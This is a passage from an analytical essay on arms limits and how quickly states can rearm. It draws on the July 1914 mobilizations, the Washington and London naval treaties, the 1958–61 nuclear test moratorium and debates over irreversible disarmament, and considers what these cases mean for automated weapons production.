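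The documents support the claim that generals thought days mattered, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Many of the most urgent statements come from officers trying to persuade hesitant ministers, and others come from memoirs whose authors had decisions to defend. Some officers probably exaggerated how hard it would be to change the plans. Germany's war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought it acceptable for Germany to mobilize two or three days after Russia because it would still finish sooner, although he wanted to move first at other points in the crisis.

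Governments also gave up time for political reasons. Germany's civilian leaders preferred to wait for Russia to mobilize first so that it would look like the aggressor, and the Prussian war ministry was furious about the lost day. France pulled its border troops back ten kilometres on 30 July (Rickard, 2007, *30 July 1914*). Leaders who thought a day's delay would lose the war would probably not have made these choices.

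Recent research also suggests that some German generals doubted they could win quickly. Stig Förster, whose work Trachtenberg uses, found that Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting. Some General Staff studies concluded that Germany could not surround and destroy the French army as the plan required. Moltke may therefore have pressed for speed because he thought Germany's chances were already poor, not because he expected a quick victory.

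Historians have also paid more attention to Russia, France and Serbia since the 2000s. Christopher Clark argued in 2012 that Russia's decisions of 24–25 July greatly increased the likelihood of a general war. 1914-1918-Online's *July Crisis 1914* (2018) takes a position between the two camps. It argues that war was not inevitable, and that while some statesmen sought mediation, others worked for a local war and accepted the risk that it would spread. On this reading, the fear of mobilizing late explains why the last three days left so little time for talks much better than it explains why governments had taken such risks by then.

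### What carries over to automated factories

The great powers mobilized in 1914 by bringing together men who had already trained and weapons that already existed. The closest modern parallel is a state that stores finished warhead parts. A state converting factories to make weapons would have more left to do than any great power did in 1914, and it could not have an army ready in two weeks unless the weapons needed very few trained operators.

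A state that rearmed late would also be in greater danger than one that mobilized late in 1914. France and Russia had standing armies that could defend some ground while the reservists arrived, and Joffre measured the harm from delay in miles of lost territory. A disarmed state would have little to defend itself with while it caught up.

Mobilization was also very hard to hide. Sazonov apparently hoped to keep general mobilization secret, and was astonished when the German ambassador arrived at his ministry the next morning with one of the red posters calling up reservists. Factories that can switch products overnight would need no public call-up. In 1914 rivals took one or two days to notice and respond, about a tenth of a two-week mobilization. In the earlier example of North and South, South took 40 days to notice and decide, nearly twice as long as North needed to build its first weapon.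 Secrecy would therefore be a much stronger reason to move first than it was in 1914.

Faster detection would reduce this incentive but would not be enough to keep the peace. Germany detected Russia's measures quickly, and its intelligence reports made Moltke press for action. His plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, so accurate news that Russia was speeding up made waiting look worse. Inspectors who report a factory conversion within hours would do more good if the rival receiving the report can safely wait while diplomats find out what it means.

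Whether a state can wait depends on its war plan. Mobilization meant war for Germany because its plan had to exploit a temporary lead and included a surprise attack on Liège in the first days. Converting a factory would likewise mean war if the government's plan for rearming called for early strikes on its rival's plants, as Schelling expected of disarmed states. A government with buried or duplicated factories would have less need for such a plan. To be able to wait, its civilian leaders would also have to know what the plan said, and Bethmann did not know about the attack on Liège.

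Automation might help most by making rearmament more flexible. Some staffs in 1914 had left themselves room to change course. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, said he could stop or reroute his troop trains without much loss of time if he learned by the fifth day whether Russia would fight (*The First World War*). Software could recalculate a production schedule in hours, so a government might convert a tenth of its plants as a warning and then change them back. But Van Evera infers that Russian officers never prepared a plan for partial mobilization because they thought it would leave the German border dangerously exposed, so the lack of a plan was probably not just due to a shortage of staff work. Generals who thought a partial conversion of factories equally dangerous would have the same reason not to prepare for one, even with good software.

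## Naval limits and shipyard capacity between the wars

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a battleship race. American yards were building ships under a 1916 programme, Japan had responded with a plan for eight large ships, and Britain had too much war debt to keep up easily. The three then agreed limits with France and Italy that lasted until the end of 1936. The agreements limited ships but left almost every shipyard alone, so they are a test of whether a cap on weapons can hold while states keep the means to build more.

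### What the treaties limited

The Washington treaty of February 1922, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in the series Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, dealt mainly with capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty listed by name the ships each power could keep, including 18 for the United States, 22 for Britain and 10 for Japan. Each power had six months to remove the guns, the ammunition and either the armour or the engines from its surplus ships, and another year to sink them or break them up.

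A power could replace a capital ship once the ship was twenty years old. With a few exceptions, mainly for Britain, France and Italy, nobody could start a replacement until November 1931. The London treaty of 1930, whose text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended this halt to the end of 1936 for the three largest navies. It also required them to dispose of nine more ships, leaving the United States and Britain with 15 each and Japan with 9.

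| Total tonnage allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | none agreed | none agreed |
| Other cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | none agreed | none agreed |
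| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | none agreed | none agreed |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | none agreed | none agreed |

Japan's delegates disagreed about what American industrial capacity meant for a treaty. According to *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, Japan had 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States but only 18 per cent of its GDP. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits would shrink an American fleet that Japan could not match (National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). But his naval aide, Katō Kanji, thought Japan needed a larger share of ships in peacetime because the Americans could build so many more once a war began. The treaty did not compensate Japan for this difference in building capacity.

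The treaty placed few limits on factories. Yards could not build oversized warships for other countries, and owners could not prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships beyond strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to expand their naval bases and repair facilities on many Pacific islands. But no clause limited slipways (the sloping berths on which yards build hulls), armour works or gun factories. The same slipways built liners and freighters, so limits on them would have hurt ordinary trade. Battleships also took so long to build that the negotiators could safely leave the yards unrestricted.

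### How long a battleship took

The Washington rules let a state start building a replacement when the old ship was 17 years old, three years before it could retire the ship. Battleships took longer than three years to build. Britain built *King George V* in 47 months from 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaties expired. The American *North Carolina* took 41 months, and Japan's *Yamato* took 49.

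Warships needed armour and turrets as well as hulls. Steelmakers had to roll and harden armour plates in heavy presses and furnaces that had few other uses. Gunmakers assembled each turret in a deep pit to test it, then took it apart and shipped it to the yard. A country with spare slipways could therefore still wait years for turrets.

Secrecy could not gain a violator much time. Japan laid down *Yamato* behind screens in November 1937, and the United States, Britain and France soon suspected that it was building beyond the old limit. In February 1938 they asked Japan for assurances, which it refused, and by the end of June they had agreed to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons. They had noticed and decided in less than eight months, about a sixth of the time Japan took to build *Yamato*. A ship laid down in July 1938 and built as fast as *North Carolina* would have been ready in December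 1941, the same month as *Yamato*.

Design work and annual budgets slowed the American response to Japan's new battleships. The United States laid down *Iowa*, its first battleship above 35,000 tons, in June 1940 and finished it in February 1943. It had also misjudged the Japanese ships, because foreign navies did not know in the 1930s that *Yamato* would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. Outsiders could tell that Japan was building a battleship much more easily than they could learn its size and armament.

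### What happened to the yards

The halt reduced British capacity, though no treaty required that reduction. Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, studied the private firms that built and armed the Royal Navy. Their naval orders in hand fell from nearly £12 million before the Washington talks to £721,000 six months after the treaty. British yards launched an average of less than 20,000 tons of warships a year between 1920 and 1936, compared with 135,000 in the five years before the First World War.

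David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had warned in 1920 that workers with special warship skills were dispersing and would be hard to replace. Building merchant ships could not keep them in practice, because freighters need no armour or turrets. The market for merchant ships also collapsed soon afterwards.

Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows the government slowly changing its mind about idle armour plants. In 1923, a minister said that some plants would have no work and that the government was making no grant to maintain them (Hansard (1923)). By 1926, the navy was giving each armour maker a share of the orders at prices that covered the higher cost of small batches, though an MP claimed that the country needed only one of its five plants (Hansard (1926)). In 1927, the navy minister called the plants "of immense national importance" (Hansard (1927)). In the year to March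 1929, the government paid armour makers £89,997 to keep their capacity, little more than 1 per cent of the price of a battleship (Hansard (1929)).

The payments preserved only part of the industry. Government planners reported in 1933 that three of the twelve leading arms firms of 1914 had closed and only Vickers could still take large orders of every kind. Vickers was also the only company left that could make turret mountings. In *Warship Building on the Clyde*, Peebles (1986) blames most of the Scottish warship builders' financial trouble on the shortage of naval contracts and doubts that many would have survived without rearmament.

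It is harder to say how much of this the treaties caused. The Treasury wanted to cut naval spending anyway, and from 1919 the government assumed in its planning that it would not fight a major war for ten years. Shipbuilders had also added about 200 slipways since 1913 and then lost most of their civilian customers. The treaties probably worsened the loss of armour and turret capacity, but some of the yards would have closed even without them.

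### Cruisers and convertible ships

The limits on capital ships pushed competition into classes that the treaties left open. The Washington treaty did not cap the number of cruisers or submarines (*Warships After London*, Pen & Sword, 2020). It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies soon treated that maximum as the standard design. An attempt to cap cruiser numbers failed at Geneva in 1927, but the London treaty did so three years later for the three largest navies. Even so, Japan and Italy built some heavy cruisers more than a tenth over the permitted size. There were no inspectors, so rivals could not reliably check the ships' tonnage.

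The Washington treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier excluded ships of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan designed a small carrier, *Ryūjō*, to fall outside it. The London treaty closed this gap in 1930 by counting carriers of any size. Japan then built submarine tenders and seaplane carriers that it could later convert into aircraft carriers. The ban on preparing merchant ships for war did not cover these ships because they belonged to the navy.

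Between 1940 and 1944 Japan converted five of these auxiliaries, along with two unfinished liners, into carriers. Converting *Zuihō* took about a year, partly because engineers had to replace its diesel engines with turbines. That was still far less than the 40 to 44 months Japan spent building each of its two newest large carriers.

Two other cases show how much the hidden margin depended on what a yard had to change. Japan armed its four *Mogami*-class cruisers with 6.1-inch guns so that they counted as light cruisers, then replaced these with 8-inch guns after the treaties expired. The change was quick because the designers had left room for the larger turrets. The battleship *Hiei* was much harder to restore. Under the London treaty, Japan had kept it as a training ship after removing its armour belt, one turret and most of its boilers. Rebuilding it took about 38 months, from late 1936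 to January 1940, but this included modernisation, so restoring only its old fighting power would have been faster.

### How the limits ended

Japanese naval officers had resented the Washington treaty's ratio since 1922, and their influence grew after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. It demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and when they refused, it left the next naval conference in January 1936.

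The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936 without Japan or Italy. It dropped the caps on total tonnage but kept limits on the size of each ship, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Each government had to tell the others a ship's planned tonnage, speed and guns, among other details, at least four months before laying the keel. The signatories had apparently given up on limiting the size of fleets and tried to prevent surprise instead.

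The treaty also contained escalator clauses, which let signatories exceed the limits if others did. It limited capital ships to 14-inch guns, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any Washington power had not accepted the lower one by April 1937. If a state outside the treaty built an oversized ship, a signatory could announce that it would do the same and act after three months of consultation. Navy General Board, a naval history site, explains the clause as a hedge by democracies that suspected their rivals but lacked solid evidence.

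The escalator clause on gun size helped the United States more than Britain. Japan never accepted the 14-inch limit, and the Americans still had time to give *North Carolina* 16-inch guns. Turrets took so long to make that Britain could not wait for Japan's decision, so all five ships of the *King George V* class carried 14-inch guns. An escalator clause is of little use to a state that must order its weapons before its rivals decide whether to accept the limit.

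Germany was outside the Washington system. In 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany build up to 35 per cent of British naval strength, but Naval Gazing (2019) notes that Germany had laid down the battleship *Gneisenau* before the agreement. The table counts battleships and battlecruisers started from 1934 onward, including those later abandoned.

| Country | Laid down, 1934–1941 | Finished by the end of 1941 |
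|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 2 |
| Britain | 8 | 3 |
| Germany | 6 | 4 |
| Japan | 4 | 1 |
| Italy | 4 | 2 |
| France | 4 | 1 |

### Who was ready

None of the three largest navies had its battleship fleet ready for war. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, its battle fleet consisted of the ten capital ships that the Washington treaty had let it keep, all rebuilt or modernised. *Yamato* entered service nine days later, almost seven years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The caps on battleships therefore shaped the naval balance for five years after they lapsed.

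Japan was better prepared in carriers. Its yards had stayed busy with cruisers, submarines and auxiliaries, and it finished two large new carriers in the four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Japan's request, the London treaty had let it lay down 19,200 tons of replacement submarines early, which kept submarine builders at work.

Britain started its battleships soonest but soon faced shortages of slipways, skilled workers, guns and armour. In January 1936 it planned to lay down ten by 1941, and later added an eleventh. Also in 1936, the government's industrial adviser, Lord Weir, reported that shipyards had few empty slipways and were close to running out of skilled workers. A later book version of *Planning and Profits* describes severe bottlenecks in large guns and armour by 1937. Britain ordered some armour from a Czech steelworks. Its last battleship, *Vanguard*, laid down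 in 1941, used stored turrets from First World War ships because new ones would have taken too long to make.

The United States had lost capacity too. Cramp, a large warship yard in Philadelphia, closed in 1927, and Congress did not fund a fleet up to the treaty limits until after 1934. But the country had far more steel, machinery and workers. In July 1940, after France fell, Congress authorised expanding the navy by about 70 per cent, and Cramp reopened. Most of the new ships arrived from 1943.

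Japanese planners estimated that their fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as the American one in late 1941 and would fall to about 50 per cent by 1943 and 30 per cent by 1944. The expected decline was one reason to attack in 1941, and Katō Kanji had raised the same danger in Washington. The treaty had fixed the number of ships but could not protect Japan from the American yards' capacity to build more. The oil embargo of 1941 made the decision more urgent, so the estimates explain the timing of the war better than its cause.

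### What made the limits hold

Slow construction protected the naval treaties from cheating. A state that secretly started a battleship in 1925 would have needed about four years to finish it, and its rivals could have started their own well before then. No signatory of the Washington treaty is known to have tried this.

Battleships took about as long to build in 1934 as in 1922, yet Japan accepted the limits in 1922 and rejected them in 1934 because its politics had changed. Britain and the United States were never close to fighting each other, and both wanted to save money, so the limits between them would probably have held even if ships had been quicker to build. Slow building mattered most after the agreement failed, because it gave the other powers years to respond.

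British historians and officials have stressed the drawbacks of compliance. A state that stops building for fourteen years loses skills that it cannot immediately recover, and Miller finds that Britain built warships more slowly and at greater cost than it needed to. However, he blames the Cabinet for ignoring early advice to ease the bottlenecks. Regular payments to armour makers were cheap, and larger payments that also covered gun and turret makers might have kept much of the lost capacity without adding any ships. The treaties did not forbid such payments, though rivals could have objected to them, as they might now object to a reserve of idle weapons plants.

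### If a ship took weeks

Suppose a country breaks a limit by building battleships on five slipways, and its rivals can build just as fast but need six months to notice and decide to respond. If each ship takes four years, the violator finishes five ships six months before its rivals finish theirs. If each ship takes six weeks, the violator has finished five batches, or 25 ships, by the time its rivals' first ships arrive in week 32. At 35,000 tons each, those 25 ships would total 875,000 tons, more than the American and Japanese caps on capital ships combined.

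With automated shipyards that could build a battleship in six weeks, the four months' notice required by the 1936 treaty would still give rivals a useful warning if the builder honoured it, because the notice would be longer than the building time. If the builder ignored it, rivals would first learn of the ships when they were almost ready. The size limits would also be harder to police, because foreign navies failed to work out *Yamato*'s true size in the four years she took to build, and they would have only six weeks to measure a new ship.

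American yards came close to this speed during the Second World War, but with much simpler ships. New yards, laid out for the purpose, welded together large sections made elsewhere, which cut the average time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, from about 230 days to about 42. Liberty ships needed no thick armour or heavy turrets, so automation would have to speed up the making of both before a battleship could be built as quickly.

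Crews would then become the main limit. A ship like *King George V* needed about 1,500 sailors, so 25 would need about 37,500, and training them would take much longer than six weeks. A treaty could count trained crews as well as ships. Rivals might also notice a sudden expansion of naval schools, but uncrewed ships would remove that warning.

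## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in the autumn of 1958 and held off for almost three years without a treaty. During that time the Soviet Union prepared to start again, while the United States dismantled most of its test equipment. A state with a bomb, a test site and a trained team can resume testing within weeks. That gives its rivals less time to respond than navies had when a rival broke the limits on battleships, which took years to build.

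### How the halt began

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests, which put Washington under heavy political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. Dwight Eisenhower first agreed with the British and Soviet leaders, Harold Macmillan and Nikita Khrushchev, to hold a conference on whether outsiders could detect secret tests. The experts met in Geneva that summer and agreed on a monitoring system. They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, a record of a December 1959 discussion.

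On 22 August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union tested. Khrushchev accepted the date for the talks but not the moratorium, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), an Energy Department history by a physicist who had helped run the American tests. Soviet tests continued until 3 November. Eisenhower complained about them in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) but kept to the suspension. The halt therefore consisted of separate national declarations that each government could withdraw, and no inspectors monitored it.

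The United States' voluntary moratorium on testing expired at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) blamed Soviet experts for the lack of progress on detecting underground tests. He said the United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce any resumption beforehand. The Soviet government had said in August 1959 that it would not test again unless the Western powers did.

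France had no part in these promises, and tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused Washington and London of dragging out the talks so that their ally could finish testing, and warned that more French tests might compel Moscow to resume. Because France was a Western power, its tests gave the Soviet government a way around its own pledge. But they are a weak explanation for the Soviet return to testing, because three of the four were very small.

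### What each side did with the pause

During the halt the Soviet Union built a test area on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, for explosions of about 100 megatons (equal to 100 million tons of TNT). *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) describes the work, drawing mainly on Russian publications. In July 1961 Khrushchev decided to resume testing and announced this at a special meeting in the Kremlin, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who designed hydrogen bombs, was the only one there to object openly. His memoirs date the meeting to 10 July.

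At the end of that month Khrushchev told John McCloy, John F. Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that his scientists were pressing him to test, that the Berlin crisis had increased the pressure, and that he had so far held off the decision. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev had already decided to test. The work on Novaya Zemlya shows that his government was keeping the option of testing open well before July, but it is weaker evidence that he had always meant to test.

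The United States dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. In January 1960, the Pentagon stopped planning for atmospheric tests. The task force that had run the Pacific tests closed on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Nevada was closer to being ready for tests. In May 1961 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, wrote that his laboratory had five devices ready to test but lacked deep enough holes and the cable to carry measurements, which would take two or three months to provide. In June the Atomic Energy Commission quietly authorised some of this work and charged part of it to research on detecting underground explosions. General Betts, who ran the commission's weapons programme, had warned that any disclosure might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith.

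American officials meanwhile argued over whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret. A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reported in August that the Soviet Union could have done so, that there was no evidence either way, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to test. Kennedy asked the members to suppose that the Soviet Union was not cheating, and that American underground tests would lead it to resume testing in the atmosphere. Panofsky and Bradbury would not have resumed testing in that case, but John Foster of the Livermore laboratory would have.

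Ogle's history, for which Foster later wrote the foreword, states that neither country tested during the halt, so the suspicion of secret testing was probably wrong. The real danger was secret preparation for tests, which the control posts under discussion in Geneva could not have found because they were meant to detect explosions.

### From September 1961 to April 1962

On 30 August, Moscow radio announced the decision to resume testing. The first explosion came 49 hours later, according to Time's *Russia*. Foster's foreword lists 45 Soviet tests in 65 days, while Russian records published since then list 59 for that autumn. The 24 atmospheric tests on Novaya Zemlya had a total yield of 86.2 megatons, more than five times the total there in 1958. Most of the tests elsewhere were far smaller.

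One bomb accounted for more than half of that yield. On 30 October a bomber dropped it by parachute, and it exploded about four kilometres above the ground. It destroyed every building in a settlement 55 kilometres away and broke windows up to 900 kilometres away. The official yield was 50 megatons, but Khalturin and colleagues prefer the 58 megatons that early Russian publications reported.

Kennedy and Macmillan responded within days by proposing an atmospheric test ban, which would not have needed inspections. According to Arms Control Today, Moscow rejected it. On 5 September, after three Soviet tests, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume.

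| | Soviet tests | US underground tests | US atmospheric tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness in mid-1961 | New test area built during the halt | Devices ready, work on holes and tunnels beginning | Task force closed, no current plans |
| Decision | July 1961 | 5 September 1961 | Announced 2 March 1962 |
| First test | 1 September 1961 | 15 September 1961 | 25 April 1962 |
| Days after the Soviet resumption | 0 | 14 | 236 |

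The United States was able to test underground ten days after Kennedy's order, probably because work had quietly begun in June. It carried out ten tests by the end of the year, all small.

Politics as well as readiness delayed the atmospheric tests. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy worried about the bad press that a test on American soil would bring, and asked Macmillan for the use of Christmas Island, a remote British possession in the Pacific. Macmillan, who feared a world outcry, wanted to know what the tests were for before he agreed, and then wanted any announcement to come with a new disarmament proposal. Kennedy's advisers were still divided.

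But the facilities mattered too. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that Kennedy was in no rush to announce his decision until the facilities were fully prepared. Foster called the return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly". He had wanted to resume sooner, so he had a reason to stress the drawbacks of waiting, but the task force did have to start again almost from nothing.

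### The safeguards of 1963

Kennedy had not wanted to be the first to resume testing, and according to his aide Theodore Sorensen, he was angry with himself for having believed the Soviet leaders. He said later in 1961 that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while its diplomats negotiated, and that the United States would be to blame if the Soviets fooled it twice.

In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections, which ended hope of a complete ban. The three governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported the treaty on condition of four safeguards, which Kennedy accepted. The United States would keep testing underground, maintain modern weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and get better at detecting violations. The Senate approved the treaty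 by 80 votes to 19. About two-thirds of the 1,030 American nuclear tests came after the treaty.

The third condition, Safeguard C, was a direct response to the events of 1961. The leader of the readiness programme set up under it suggested Ogle's history as background for anyone who might have to resume testing after another halt. But the safeguard was hard to maintain. According to Foster, by 1985 underground testing sustained only a small fraction of the capability needed for atmospheric tests. The underground programme and the laboratories lasted better because their staff had regular work, which Britain's armour makers lacked between the wars.

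### How much the Soviet Union gained

At the Kremlin meeting in July 1961, Sakharov argued that new tests would have little technical value and would damage international security. Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, who worked on the 50-megaton bomb, wrote in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) that it never had any military significance. They describe it as a one-time show of force that at most helped the treaty talks indirectly.

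The smaller tests were probably worth more. Time reported in 1962 that they had greatly increased the explosive power of Soviet warheads for their weight and opened the way to more powerful missiles. The American government used this argument to justify its own tests, so the gain may have been exaggerated. Before the Soviet tests, Bradbury and a colleague had expected new testing to perhaps double the yield of large American weapons for their weight. Even after the Soviet tests, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the United States would be safe without atmospheric tests. The eight-month lead therefore seems to have given the Soviet Union useful data but no advantage that it could turn into a threat.

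It is harder to judge whether the halt helped produce the treaty. The accompanying Geneva talks gave both sides years of practice with the details, and in 1963 Soviet negotiators accepted, with two changes, a draft that Britain and the United States had written in August 1962. But Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public fear of fallout, which the return to testing revived. Soviet weapon scientists shared that fear, and Adamskii (also spelled Adamsky) has described how they pressed their leaders to ban all but underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis also came between the halt and the treaty. On this evidence, the return to testing contributed at least as much to the treaty as the halt did.

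### Test readiness today

The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The present halt therefore depends largely on national decisions, as the first did, though it has lasted much longer.

A presidential directive requires the United States to stay ready to test. According to the NNSA's 2017 stockpile plan, a simple test would take six to ten months to prepare if the government waived some normal procedures. A test with full instruments would take two to three years, and a test to develop a new kind of weapon would take about five. Even the simple test would take much longer to prepare than the tests of 1961, when the test teams had been idle for less than three years.

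On 29 October 2025 Trump told the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clarify whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that experts agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, giving them a chance to catch up.

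Officials have since narrowed the instruction but have not settled its meaning. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere (Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026)). In March DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions. He repeated the charge that Russia and China had carried out secret tests, which both deny, and called this an intolerable disadvantage (Reuters' *State Dept* (2026)). In May the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there was still no technical need for explosive tests, though the president might have other reasons to order one (TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*).

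The United States had not carried out an explosive nuclear test by the start of October. On 30 September the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated "decoupling", in which a tester muffles the shock by exploding a bomb inside a large cavity. Washington accuses China of conducting this kind of test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). In 1959 American scientists had raised the possibility of hiding tests this way, and it became one of the reasons the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections.

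### Notice and preparation

In September 1961, Kennedy needed either warning of Soviet test preparations or preparations of his own. Better detection of explosions would not have helped him, since the Soviet Union announced its tests. Eisenhower's promise of advance notice had covered only American tests. The 1963 treaty requires a state that withdraws to give three months' notice. The United States had taken almost eight months to return to atmospheric testing, so the notice would have covered less than half of that time unless Safeguard C, the US commitment to stay ready to resume such tests, shortened it.

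Staying equally ready also has risks. Betts was right that visible preparations could have damaged the talks, and a Soviet government that saw them might have resumed testing sooner. An agreement could reduce these risks by stating what each side may keep ready, as the proposals for regulated rebuilding capacity would. The 1958 declarations did not mention preparation, so preparing the new test area did not violate them.

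A halt in weapons production at automated plants would have the same weakness. If the plants kept making civilian goods, neither side would lose readiness the way the American test teams did. But a state that meant to resume first could secretly write and test the programs for making weapons, which would be much harder to notice than a new test area in the Arctic.

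## Whether disarmament can be irreversible when designs are software

Inspectors can watch a government cut up its missiles and melt down its plutonium pits, but it would probably still have digital copies of its warhead designs. It might also keep the simulation codes that predict how a warhead behaves and AI models that can explain both. Schell assumed that nobody can erase such knowledge. Diplomats have nevertheless promised since 2000 to make disarmament irreversible. Two Edinburgh researchers have argued that the ability to make a bomb can fade even if the documents survive.

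### A promise without a definition

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed thirteen practical steps towards nuclear disarmament at their 2000 review conference. The fifth applied a "principle of irreversibility" to disarmament and arms control, without saying what it required. The 2010 conference paired irreversibility with transparency and verification, but Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament* calls it the least developed of the three. A draft final document from the August 2022 conference said that irreversibility needed further work, but Russia blocked the document's adoption over its wording on Ukraine.

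Britain and Norway have paid for much of the research since then. Their foreign ministries sponsored four dialogues between March 2022 and March 2025, according to Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025* (2025), and funded a project led by King's College London. Britain is enlarging its arsenal, so critics suspect that the research is a substitute for disarming. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, written as part of the project, Ritchie (2023) considers this criticism valid but still thinks the research could help prepare for disarmament.

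Most of these researchers treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. A 2011 study by VERTIC, a British verification group, placed disarmament on a scale according to how costly and difficult rearming would be. At the low end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps everything else, including the parts. At the high end, it also gives up its means of production. Ritchie would extend the scale to limits on civilian reactors and even on conventional forces. He places the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons towards the high end because it requires members to eliminate or convert all their weapons facilities. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

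In 2018, a working group chaired by Britain and the Netherlands distinguished "adequate" irreversibility from "total" irreversibility, which no state can guarantee. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, looks for political, legal and technical measures that would make particular steps adequately irreversible. How much is adequate depends on how quickly rivals can respond, so a two-year delay in rearming might be enough where a three-week delay would not.

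### Skills that documents leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so copy into documents or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which they learn by doing the work, usually alongside someone who already can. From the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers, they concluded that bomb-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented", and a later government would have to do something closer to reinventing the bomb than copying it.

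According to their summary for The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos in the Second World War because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

Later programmes give the argument about know-how only weak support. Soviet scientists had detailed American design information from spies, but still needed four years after the war to test a bomb. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took from 1947 to 1952. But both countries spent much of that time building reactors and producing plutonium.

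The United States since the Cold War is a better test, because it has had far more plutonium than it needs. Ritchie describes how its weapons complex began to deteriorate in the 1990s, when senior officials lost interest, experienced staff left and unsafe plants closed. His clearest example is nuclear testing. The directive to stay ready to test dates from 1993, but in 2016 John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos official, judged that there was "essentially no test readiness" and that the process would have to be reinvented.

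Ritchie concludes that disarmed states would struggle to keep a weapons complex ready to restart. If he is right, lasting disarmament would be easier to achieve, but states would have trouble sustaining weaponless deterrence. He calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has disarmed. Congress responded to the decline in weapons knowledge by paying for new laboratories and simulation programmes, so a government can do a good deal to preserve this knowledge if it wants to.

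### Fogbank

The best-documented case of lost know-how is Fogbank, a classified material used in some American warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant, apart from a small pilot line. In 2000 it needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had left.

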